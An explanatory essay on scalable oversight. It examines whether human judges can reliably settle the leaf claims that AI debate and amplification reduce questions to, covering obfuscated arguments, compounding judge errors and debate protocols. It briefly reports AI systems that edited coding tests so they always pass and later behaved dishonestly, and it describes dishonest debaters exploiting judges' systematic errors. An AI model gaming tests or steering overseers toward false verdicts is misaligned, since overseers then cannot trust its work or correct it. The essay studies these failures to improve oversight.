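# Can human judges reliably settle the single claims that debate and amplification hand them?

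## How debate and amplification end in a claim that a person must judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work people can no longer check properly by themselves. Developers train AI systems partly on human verdicts. A person approves or disapproves of an output, and training makes approved behaviour more likely. Some tasks don't need a human verdict because a program can run the code or check the proof. Many others have no test that captures everything that matters, so the verdict has to come from a person who may understand the task less well than the system does.

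*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many small decisions, each with several plausible options. The agent may also have broken rules that nobody thought to write down, for instance by computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to grade the finished paper as a whole. Bad grading can also teach AI systems to cheat. In slightly misconfigured coding exercises, AI systems have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and some of those systems went on to behave dishonestly in tasks unrelated to coding.

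Debate and amplification are two proposals for getting a usable human verdict on a question too hard to judge directly. Both date from 2018 and come from overlapping groups of researchers at OpenAI. Both break the question into smaller ones until a person can judge what is left. The claims that nobody breaks down further are called leaf claims, and both proposals depend on people judging enough of them correctly.

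### The two proposals

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets debate up as a zero-sum game. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides who won. Training rewards the winner. The debates serve only to produce this reward, so a trained system can answer questions without debating. The method depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to give the right answer and defend it honestly. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to imitate human judges to decide most debates. That model would also learn any mistake the judges make consistently.

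Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser, who argues for a single answer. In most studies, that answer is correct half the time. If judges do better with two debaters than with one consultant, some of their accuracy in debate comes from the debaters opposing each other.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version of amplification in which a person works with copies of the current AI system, rather than judging between opponents as in debate. The person splits a hard question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, so its copies are more helpful in the next round. At first the copies are useless, and the person can answer only the simplest questions. The system learns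 to imitate those answers, the person uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. For example, to compare two designs for a public transit system, the person might ask about usefulness, cost and risks. The person might then split the cost question into construction and maintenance, and for construction ask the system to find comparable projects and estimate what they cost.

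Neither paper tested whether a person could judge the final claims. In the amplification experiments, a hand-written algorithm split the questions, and the answers to the simplest ones were correct by construction. In the debate experiment, the judge was an image classifier. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time, and they could not lie about a pixel. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when six pixels were picked at random, and 88.9% of the time when the opposing programs picked them, each having committed to its answer in advance. That is a real gain from opposition, but claims about the world are usually open to dispute in a way that revealed pixels are not. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI conceded that people might judge badly even "after the agents zoom in on the simplest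 possible disputed facts".

### A holiday question, followed to the bottom

The standard example in this literature is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

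Behind this short exchange stands an argument tree: a claim, the subclaims that support it, the subclaims under those, and so on. Beth Barnes, a researcher who worked on debate at OpenAI, split the same question into climate, flight prices and passport rules in an interview with Filan (2021). Suppose that the flight leaves in five weeks. Bob's side of the tree might then look like this:

- Bali is a better holiday for this traveller than Alaska.
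  - Bali will be warmer on the travel dates.
  - The flight to Bali fits the budget.
  - For this traveller, warmth matters more than wilderness.
  - The passport will arrive before departure.
    - Expedited service takes two weeks.
    - The flight leaves in five weeks.
    - If both of these are true, the passport arrives in time.

The lines with nothing beneath them are the leaf claims. In a debate, the judge rules on only one of them. Alice attacks the line about the passport, Bob supports it with the three lines below it, and Alice denies that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge then decides whether that last claim is true, perhaps using a line Bob has quoted from the passport office's website, and doesn't need to form an opinion about beaches. If the judge rules for Bob on this claim, Bob wins the whole question.

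Two rules keep the debate on a single line of argument. First, a debater who changes course loses. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she has admitted that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Second, the debate ends when one side gives up hope of changing the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first feels sure. For example, the judge may feel quite certain on hearing "Bali", having forgotten about the passport. In the 2018 version, the judge reads the whole exchange, which is short. In later, recursive versions, the debaters narrow the dispute over many rounds, and the judge rules only on the last subclaim.

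### Four kinds of leaf claim

The leaves of the holiday tree are different kinds of claims, and a person may judge some kinds well but not others. The judge's tools also vary. An "unaided" judge has no AI adviser for the leaf itself and no specialist to ask, but still has some tools.

Some leaves are about what a text says. The research organisation Ought (2020) built argument trees about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. Someone who had read the whole review made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations, and picked quotes to support it. A second reader picked quotes against it. The judges saw only the quotes and used ordinary reading comprehension to estimate how likely the claim was to be true. A few quotes can be too little evidence. One review called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which a judge could easily take to mean high-school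 pupils. Ebert meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and would not fit into a short quote.

The passport claim is about a fact in the world, as were the COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), whose human judges included people sceptical of the scientific consensus. For such claims the judge has general knowledge and, in some set-ups, a search engine. Access to a search engine matters a good deal, because a judge who can open the passport office's website has an easy job, while one who must choose between Alice's word and Bob's may be guessing.

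A search engine is little help in judging whether one step follows from another. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a long proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. One debater, Alice, denies that the object is therefore unique. A judge with basic mathematical training can rule against her without knowing what any of the terms mean. The judge has only general reasoning to rely on, and Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy. They ask whether a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

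Finally, the judge may have to say which of two answers is better. Sometimes one of them is correct, as in the debates that Barnes organised, where people who knew physics argued over physics problems in front of online workers who knew little about the subject. Often, though, the choice depends on priorities, such as how much warmth matters compared with wilderness or, for the transit system, which risks are acceptable and how to trade costs now against costs later. The judge then relies on general knowledge and a sense of what the person asking wants, and may have nothing to look up.

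The judge has limited time in all four cases, and a claim that a careful person could settle in an afternoon may be impossible to settle in five minutes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count human time among the most expensive resources in any such scheme. Irving and colleagues had already suggested tests in which the experts get much more time than the judge.

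### Many leaf judgments or one

In amplification, the final answer depends on the whole tree. It combines the answers below it, which combine the answers below them, and the system that supplies them learned its simplest answers from people. Ought's method, factored evaluation, does the same for arguments by sending each step to different judges, who do not see the rest. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid. Evaluating 49 two-layer trees this way took 1,552 judgments on 207 steps, or about 32 judgments per tree. Under this strict rule, if the verdict on each step were right nine times in ten and the errors were independent, a sound argument of four steps would be accepted only about 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power).

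Debate follows one branch of the tree. In Barnes's description, one debater has the tree in mind and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent searches hard and still ends at a sound leaf, the judge has some evidence that the whole tree is sound. Debate is also much easier to organise. By her count, a tree with 30 nodes takes 30 people, while a debate takes two debaters and a judge.

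Counting primes shows how much can depend on that one leaf. There are 172 prime numbers below 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and since her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after ten splits a single number remains, say 1,007. The judge has done some addition along the way and now has to decide whether 1,007 is prime. Checking the whole tree would have taken 1,024 such judgments. Since 1,007 is 19 times 53, Alice loses if the judge decides correctly. But a judge in a hurry might well think it looks prime, and then the false total stands.

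Theorists have calculated how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In one scheme that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, Alice writes out every step of a long computation and Bob points to the one step he disputes. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks only that step. For a circuit of about a million elementary logical operations, the judge has to read 23 bits.

Real arguments rarely split that cleanly, and Li and colleagues deal with looser ones. Suppose an AI agent defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of 99 published papers support it. If the agent lists 66 supporting papers, the opponent can pick one at random instead of reading them all. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported, and a random pick finds one of these about a quarter of the time. If the agent lists only 50, a single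 bad paper would overturn the majority, and the agent loses for relying on such a fragile argument. With three layers of this kind, the opponent reaches a false leaf in about one debate out of 64, so the debate has to run some multiple of 64 times, which is still far fewer than the 970,299 leaves of the full tree. These guarantees treat human judgment as a black box that returns the right answer when asked.

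A person judges only one leaf in a debate, which changes the human error rate that matters. Amplification needs people to be right about leaves in general. In a debate, Alice can choose where to put the false prime, and she has good reason to choose a composite number that looks prime. A judge's average accuracy may therefore overstate how reliable debate is.

### What the 2025 safety case assumes about people

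A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one for an AI company that uses an agent to do AI research and trains it through debate to give correct answers. They assume that the agent does not hold back winning strategies during training, and that no debater can win with a false argument so tangled that neither side can find the flaw. They also assume "good human input", meaning that human verdicts, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that reach a judge.

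This last assumption matters more than its place in the list suggests. The agent is useful for questions that have no answer key, so nobody can check its answers against one. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and call a simulated human judge at every leaf. Running M would take far too much computation, but debate is supposed to reach the same answers, or nearly the same, by following single paths. Even if someone proved that it does, the truth of M's answers would still depend on the judges at the leaves, and a debate that worked perfectly would reproduce those judges' errors.

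Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out during training. They worry instead about systematic error, a mistake that most judges make on the same kind of claim. They would want evidence from trial debates, and from fields such as mathematics where researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers. They acknowledge that results from mathematics may not carry over to fields without known answers, that judges may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is hard to say how much systematic error is acceptable.

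They also chose a favourable setting, in which the questions are only about AI research, no value judgments are involved, and a handful of mistakes cannot do much damage. Even there, they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish, and their list of open problems includes the very basic question "How good are humans at giving correct answers in verifiable domains".

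## The view that people can settle these claims

Defenders of debate claim that a well-run debate will end on an easy question, so their case doesn't depend on people judging hard questions well. Sam Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that any answer we rely on should lead back to a point where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The arguments for this view require different things of the judge, from noticing a contradiction to knowing what they themselves think or want.

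### Refuting a lie is easier than telling one

People can often check work that they could not have done. Someone who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one. Irving and colleagues build on this by having a second system point out a flaw when an answer is too hard to check, so that the person has to judge only the flaw. If the alleged flaw is also too hard to judge, the first system can say what is wrong with the objection. The exchange goes on until the person can see which system is right.

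Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, to illustrate how far this could reach. They replace the person with a program that must finish in a reasonable time. Working alone, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If it can check a solution that someone else proposes, it can handle harder ones. If two perfect players argue in front of it, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. Perfect play in Go with a turn limit is one such problem. A novice can judge a "debate" between two Go champions because they only have to know the rules and count the score at the end. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real judges make mistakes and real debaters don't play perfectly.

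A game that Irving and Askell (2019) describe move by move in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* best illustrates why the liar should lose a debate. Two players see a photograph of a dog, and the judge doesn't. The honest player marks a rectangle and says it contains a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest player replies that if the ear sloped that way, part of the head would be in a place where there is only brick. The liar answers that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest player says there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the head, and marks a patch that is all one colour, at which point the liar resigns.

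With every reply, the liar had to invent another fact about the picture that fit the earlier ones, while the honest player could just look at the picture. By the end they were arguing about whether a small patch contained an edge.

The honest player usually wins this game in informal play, but Irving and Askell are wary of the result. A judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds. A human liar would struggle to invent details that quickly, but an AI system might not.

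The argument holds only if judges notice a contradiction when someone shows it to them and then give up their earlier belief. Irving and colleagues worry about the second condition. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Amplification relies on a similar assumption, and it also requires the person to think of the subquestions that would expose a wrong answer. Telling a lie therefore has to be harder than finding the questions that expose it.

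### What an opponent leaves unchallenged

In the photograph game, each player may reveal only one pixel to the judge, but players can also make claims about pixels without revealing them. If Alice falsely says that a certain pixel is green, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, Irving and colleagues treat this as an admission that she told the truth. The judge can then accept many claims without checking any of them.

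Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, think that human judges reason this way. In their hidden-text study, judges were right 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% with one consultant, even though the debaters showed them less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancy). They suggest that a consultant's claims carry little weight without evidence, so the consultant has to keep quoting the story. A debater's claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the same story fails to refute it.

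This reading is plausible, but the quotes are weak evidence for it. Consultants quoted more mostly because their sessions were longer, averaging 4 rounds compared with 2.7 for debates. Per round, they quoted only about a tenth more than debaters did. A direct test would vary whether the opponent could answer a particular claim and measure how much the judge trusted that claim.

The same reasoning underlies a common reply to the worry that debate will train AI systems to manipulate people. When a listener raised this worry after Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael answered that we have to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation.

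The judge can learn something from an opponent's silence only if the opponent knew enough to object. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debaters to be evenly matched, which developers can arrange by using the same model for both. Even then, an argument may contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

The opponent must also have had room to object, and the rules of debate make silence hard for the judge to interpret. Bob needs to expose only one flaw in Alice's case, so he may ignore her other claims without conceding them. In competitive debating between people, a side loses credit for every argument it fails to answer. Irving and colleagues say that judges may find this difference unintuitive and, if so, would need explicit instructions. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.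 The argument from silence thus assumes that people can tell whether an unanswered claim deserves more trust or the opponent just chose to attack something else.

### A handful of judgments per debate

A judge who must rule on hundreds of claims will rush. If each debate needs only one or two rulings, the judge can spend an afternoon on each ruling or give it to a team.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how little the judge has to read. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, in the debate and in the problem's own data, to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays well, whatever the dishonest debater does. Their main theorem is that the problems debate can decide efficiently (PSPACE with some fixed advice for each input size) are exactly those for which this number grows with the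 logarithm of the size of the data. Multiplying the data by a thousand therefore adds a modest number of bits, while reading everything would take a thousand times as long. For an input of a million bits, they put the number at around 20.

The judge can't read much less than that. Twenty yes-or-no readings can lead the judge to about a million different places in the data, so with fewer readings some of the data could never affect the verdict. To keep the readings close to this minimum, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate, then apply the scheme from the circuit example to the judge's evaluation of it. The judge then has to check only the one step Bob disputes. Even if a full evaluation took about a trillion steps, the judge would read only about 43 bits.

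The judge in this theorem, though, only reads a few bits and applies a fixed rule, which is much simpler than making a human judgment. The debaters also have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many questions about human values a debate would need.

In the earlier paper *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) start with the example of an AI system that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every draft in full. They show that if people could verify the system's reasoning by reading all of it carefully, two competing systems can get it verified with a fixed number of human judgments, however long the reasoning is. Li and colleagues note that this number can be as low as one, but the debaters then have to do far more work. In the example of the 99 papers, the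 debaters might have to go through every leaf of the tree to save the judge's time.

Far more judgments are needed once people disagree with each other. Suppose that an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, the raters vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's protocol, the vote must fall within about a sixth of a percentage point of her prediction, and measuring it that precisely takes roughly 20 million ratings. That figure is for a fairly forgiving case, in which a small shift in the raters' opinions moves the final answer by no more than the same amount. The constants were chosen to make a proof work, and a practical version could presumably use looser ones. Still, even if the number of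 judgments doesn't grow with the task, it can be far too large for people to spend an afternoon on each one.

If each debate needs only one human ruling, the budget looks manageable. Judging 10,000 debates at two hours each would take about ten people working for a year. It is less clear that those hours would improve the verdicts. A reply in the comments under Irving's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) says only that "in some cases" a larger team with more expertise and more time will give more accurate answers, but the argument works only if this is true of leaf claims in general. A larger team with more time can help when a judge has misread a sentence or forgotten a fact, but it helps much less when the rest of the team would make the same mistake.

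### When the human answer is the right answer

One leaf of the holiday tree was the claim that warmth matters more to this traveller than wilderness. Nobody can look that up, and if the traveller thinks it over and agrees, there is nothing further to check. Some formal work treats every leaf claim this way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras write that for a contract "correctness is defined by human judgement". Li and colleagues define the true answer at each leaf mathematically as whatever the human judge replies, so under their definition the judge cannot be wrong about a leaf.

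This definition makes sense for the traveller's tastes but not for the passport, whose arrival date doesn't depend on what a judge believes. The formal models don't separate the two cases. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use a single "oracle" to represent human judgments, search results and sensor readings, and they concede in their conclusion that human judgment is fallible and that a real oracle will probably be flawed. For factual leaves, then, the definition keeps the proofs simple but gives no reason to trust the judge.

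People may answer differently after more thought, even on matters of taste. Irving and Askell take the right answer to be the one a person would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time and help in avoiding biases. Such a person would have reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which their views have settled. A real judge with five minutes is in a very different position, so the argument assumes that people have a settled view to reach and that their answer in a debate comes close to it.

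Irving and Askell are unsure about the first of these. They say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people, and they expect some disagreements to survive any amount of reflection. Michael doubts the second, saying in the same talk that what people think they want is often not what they want, and that no ideal self exists who could supervise the training. The argument is most convincing for small choices that mainly affect the person asking, like the holiday, and much less so for policy questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

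### Why this needs experiments on people

Proofs about debate take the judge's abilities as given. Irving and Askell mainly argue that only experiments on people can show what those abilities are, and they wrote their paper to recruit social scientists to run these experiments.

Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. The honest debater helps a biased judge who is willing to adjust become less biased, but a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed gives both debaters a reason to appeal to it, and ends up worse off than without a debate. If this is right, debate works above some level of judge ability and fails below it. They call this threshold an intuition, say it might differ widely between questions, and don't claim to know which side of it people are on.

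In 2019, AI systems were far from able to debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. The experiments would test whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. They would ask about the winning strategy because honesty might beat an amateur liar but lose to a practised one. Each question needs a correct answer that the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, and a plausible wrong answer. The judge must also be able to check some of the facts, since a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be pointless.

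Their preferred realistic test has two experts argue in front of a lay judge. They tried it informally with questions from theoretical computer science, and in the first debate the judge picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realise this and so never corrected the mistake. An honest debater can therefore refute every lie and still lose if the judge misunderstands the question. For the second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

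Irving and Askell take some encouragement from research on forecasting, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training also improved forecasters in general. There might similarly be "superjudges" whom developers could find or train. But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, while debate is meant for questions without known answers, since developers who had the answers could train on them directly. Experimenters therefore have to identify good judges on topics where the answer is known and hope that they judge equally well elsewhere. One question Irving and Askell put to social scientists is whether judging skill carries over from one field to another.

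## The view that people cannot settle these claims

A human judge may be right about nearly all small claims and still fail, because a long argument offers many chances to be wrong and a debater may learn to find the claims the judge gets wrong. Much of the case against human judges comes from people who worked on debate and amplification, including Barnes, Christiano and Irving.

### Small error rates add up

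If a judge is wrong about each of an argument tree's 20 leaf claims 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the judge gets all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). Any scheme that needs every leaf judged correctly, as Ought's strict rule did, will usually fail with this judge. To get all 20 right 95% of the time, the judge could be wrong about only one leaf in 390.

Debate can have the same problem, even though the judge rules on a single leaf, because a debater who wants to win will choose that leaf strategically. If the debaters picked it at random, the verdict would be right 95% of the time, whatever the size of the tree. But suppose Alice is honest and all 20 of her leaves are true, while Bob is dishonest and can predict which true claims this judge will reject. Bob needs only one such claim, and there is a 64% chance that the tree contains at least one. His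 choice of leaf therefore raises the error rate from 5% to 64%, even though the judge is no less accurate than before.

A real Bob would know the judge less well, so his chances would fall somewhere between those two figures. A dishonest Alice is in a harder position, because an honest Bob picks the leaf. If her argument contains two false leaves, she needs the judge to be wrong about both, which happens one time in 400. Otherwise, Bob can take the debate to a leaf that the judge would recognize as false. But Alice has the advantage of choosing the falsehood, as with the false prime, and she may need only one.

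These figures assume that errors on different leaves are independent. If the judge instead got every leaf wrong in one tree out of 20 and made no other mistakes, the error rate per leaf would still be 5%, but only 5% of trees would contain an error for Bob to exploit. At the other extreme, the errors could be spread so evenly that every tree contains exactly one. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how safe a debate is without a measure of how the errors cluster.

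Voting easily reduces independent errors. If five such judges vote on each leaf, the majority is wrong about one time in 860, and all 20 leaves are right 98% of the time. Christiano makes a similar point in *universality and security amplification*, where he imagines many copies of himself working together. If each copy turns destructive by chance on one day in a million, a large group will rarely contain more than one destructive copy. He treats situations that themselves cause the failure as a separate problem, which voting does not solve. If one leaf in a hundred is a claim that nearly everyone gets wrong, about 18% of 20-leaf trees contain such a leaf, however many people vote.

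Defenders can also reply that a good argument shouldn't depend on every one of its leaves. The protocol of Li and colleagues has a rule against fragile arguments for this reason. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that is fragile and yet relies on fuzzy human judgment at each step. In their example of the 99 papers, an agent with 66 on its side could leave out a few that the judge would misread and still have a comfortable majority. This helps when there is plenty of overlapping evidence, but not in the passport example, where the processing time and the departure date both have to be right.

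### Arguments in which almost every step is true

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that arose in physics debates Barnes organised. Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win by being evasive or ambiguous, the researchers changed the rules to stop it. But a dishonest debater could often defend a false answer with a long argument in which nearly every step was true, and the researchers found no rule to stop this. Both debaters know the answer is false, so they know the argument has a flaw somewhere, but neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

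They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a code-breaking challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows the number isn't prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater names a number X and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it.

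At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. In the earlier example about counting primes, Bob could count for himself, so he always knew which half of the range to attack. Here, knowing which half to attack at every split would amount to factoring RSA-2048. The search only has to cover numbers up to the square root, since any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than that. Halving this range about 1,024 times leaves a single candidate, and the judge can easily check whether it divides RSA-2048. But if the honest debater guesses at every split, the chance that the last candidate is the factor is about 1 in 10^308.

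The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, insisting that it contains a mistake somewhere while admitting to not knowing where. The judge then has two long arguments, one with every step correct and the other with almost every step correct, so checking a step means telling "certain" from "almost certain". In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, this often meant being at least 99% confident about a leaf, which they say is probably unreasonable.

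Ordinary human error makes it close to hopeless to tell a sound argument from a flawed one by checking random steps. The earlier judge, who is wrong 5% of the time, would reject 5% of the steps from a sound argument and 5.09% of the steps from an argument with one flaw per thousand steps. Telling the two arguments apart by counting rejections would take hundreds of thousands of verdicts.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that a proof about a primality test is fairly short, so if nobody can find a mistake in it, there probably isn't one, whereas factoring is known to be hard. They find the physics arguments more troubling because the honest and dishonest ones look alike. Honest arguments can also be long, and a single error can invalidate them, so a judge who rejects every argument of this kind will reject true answers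 along with false ones.

Amplification has the same difficulty in another form. The person may split a question into subquestions that the system can't answer, and the resulting tree of subquestions can look just like a good one until someone expands every branch.

If the problem is general, debate loses much of the power that the comparison with complexity theory suggested it had. The PSPACE result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know where the flaw was. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate between limited debaters can verify only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to search, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. Such arguments might still be too long for an unaided person to follow.

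There is little evidence that the problem is general. Barnes told Filan that her team had come up with a number of these arguments and looked them over, but hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that a debater can always produce one. She noted that someone who knows mechanics might find a particular argument suspicious because using energy is usually simpler. In a comment on the 2020 post, a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Even so, Barnes said that the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

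*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gave the main reply five years later. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how probable each one is instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one estimate and says it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until the judge can rule on what is left. If Alice is lying and can't locate the flaw herself, Bob can use about as much computing power as she does to find estimates that she can fault no better than by tossing a coin. Lying therefore gains her almost nothing on average.

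Some honest arguments also lose. Alice can be sure of winning with a true answer only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates for the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. The protocol rejects a true answer that has only unstable arguments behind it, because it can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but somebody then has to decide whether the evidence is independent. They ask, but do not answer, whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could decide this accurately.

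Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment under the post but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She had always understood the problem as how to rescue honest arguments, since a judge can defeat dishonest ones by rejecting everything suspicious. The stability condition rules out any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. She still saw hope that obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare in practice, or that someone might design a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. Irving agreed with her. He added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, so the lack of reports from them is little evidence that it is absent.

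Li and colleagues have since shown that better rules alone won't remove the limit. If a conclusion needs all 20 of its subclaims, an opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is has one chance in 20 of picking it. Over three such layers the chance is one in 8,000, compared with one in 64 in the example of the 99 papers, where a majority is enough. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can improve on this kind of growth in the odds against finding the flaw if it uses human judges only for verdicts. To do better, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

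### Knowledge that an expert cannot spell out

Even an honest expert with no opponent may be unable to convince a layperson. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but they can far less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies the same confidence and that a layperson can check step by step. Experts have concepts that shorten their own reasoning, and they trust those concepts partly from experience. A physicist who has worked through many problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't. This feeling may be reliable, but it isn't an argument that a judge can check.

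Christiano gives the example of translation in *unsupervised translation as a safety problem*. An AI system that has read enough Spanish and English may translate well between them. To win a debate about the meaning of one word, it would need to cite the texts that taught it that meaning, and like a bilingual person, it doesn't remember them. Christiano calls this a core open question for alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

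In principle, a debater could defend such an intuition by citing its record. It might claim that a rule of thumb worked well on both halves of its training data, and invite its opponent to dispute one half. Barnes described this to Filan as the classic approach, but said it fails because a system that learns efficiently will have thrown that information away. She saw some reason for hope in the training itself. Debate rewards a system for explaining its reasoning convincingly, so a system trained this way might keep its reasons in a form it can report. People may be bad at this only because it was never very useful to them. Barnes didn't offer evidence that training has this effect.

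Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the 2025 safety case, has proposed a way to test debates about intuition. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, which the judge can't see, and debate whether it uses a certain other theorem. The dishonest debater can present a valid proof that isn't the one in the book, so the judge can't settle the question by checking the logic. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

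It matters a good deal here whether the judge has to check an answer or the system has to find one. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises this issue about HCH, an idealised form of amplification in which a person can consult unlimited copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan once heard a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, where the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. He immediately gave a continued fraction that solved all such puzzles, and said the answer had simply come to his mind. Anyone can check the solution, house 204 on a street of 288, by adding up the numbers on each side, which total 20,706. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of Ramanujan's claims, but it's much less clear that a crowd of people reasoning in explicit steps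 would have found them.

When an answer has a checkable proof, the objection is weaker against debate than against amplification, because a debater may find the answer by any means. The word in the translation example has no such proof, so the objection applies to both methods.

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) questions amplification by imagining workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and stop after one day. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He chose this method because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to use it. The workers might still succeed by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understands,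 but then they could judge each step well and still not know whether the program as a whole was doing something harmful.

Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be split up, and that experiments should settle the question. He expected amplification to manage tasks that seemed to him even harder than this one, but he wanted to test simpler ones first. If the aim is only a correct answer, Yudkowsky's workers are less worrying than Yudkowsky suggests, because a chain of correct steps gives a correct result whether or not anyone understands it. But they would be a serious problem for an overseer who wants to know what a plan is for.

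### When the experts are wrong together

In the cases so far, the expert has known the answer and the difficulty has been conveying it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider work on which the experts' own judgment is unreliable. All four researchers, who include Irving and Pfau, are at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They examine the plan to have AI agents do alignment research and produce the evidence that the next, more capable system is safe. They argue that this evidence could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

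Their argument centres on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can't say exactly what makes something a bus, for example, but they reliably recognise one in a photograph. Judging what a set of experiments implies is hard to supervise. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, despite the lack of evidence for it, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon the idea.

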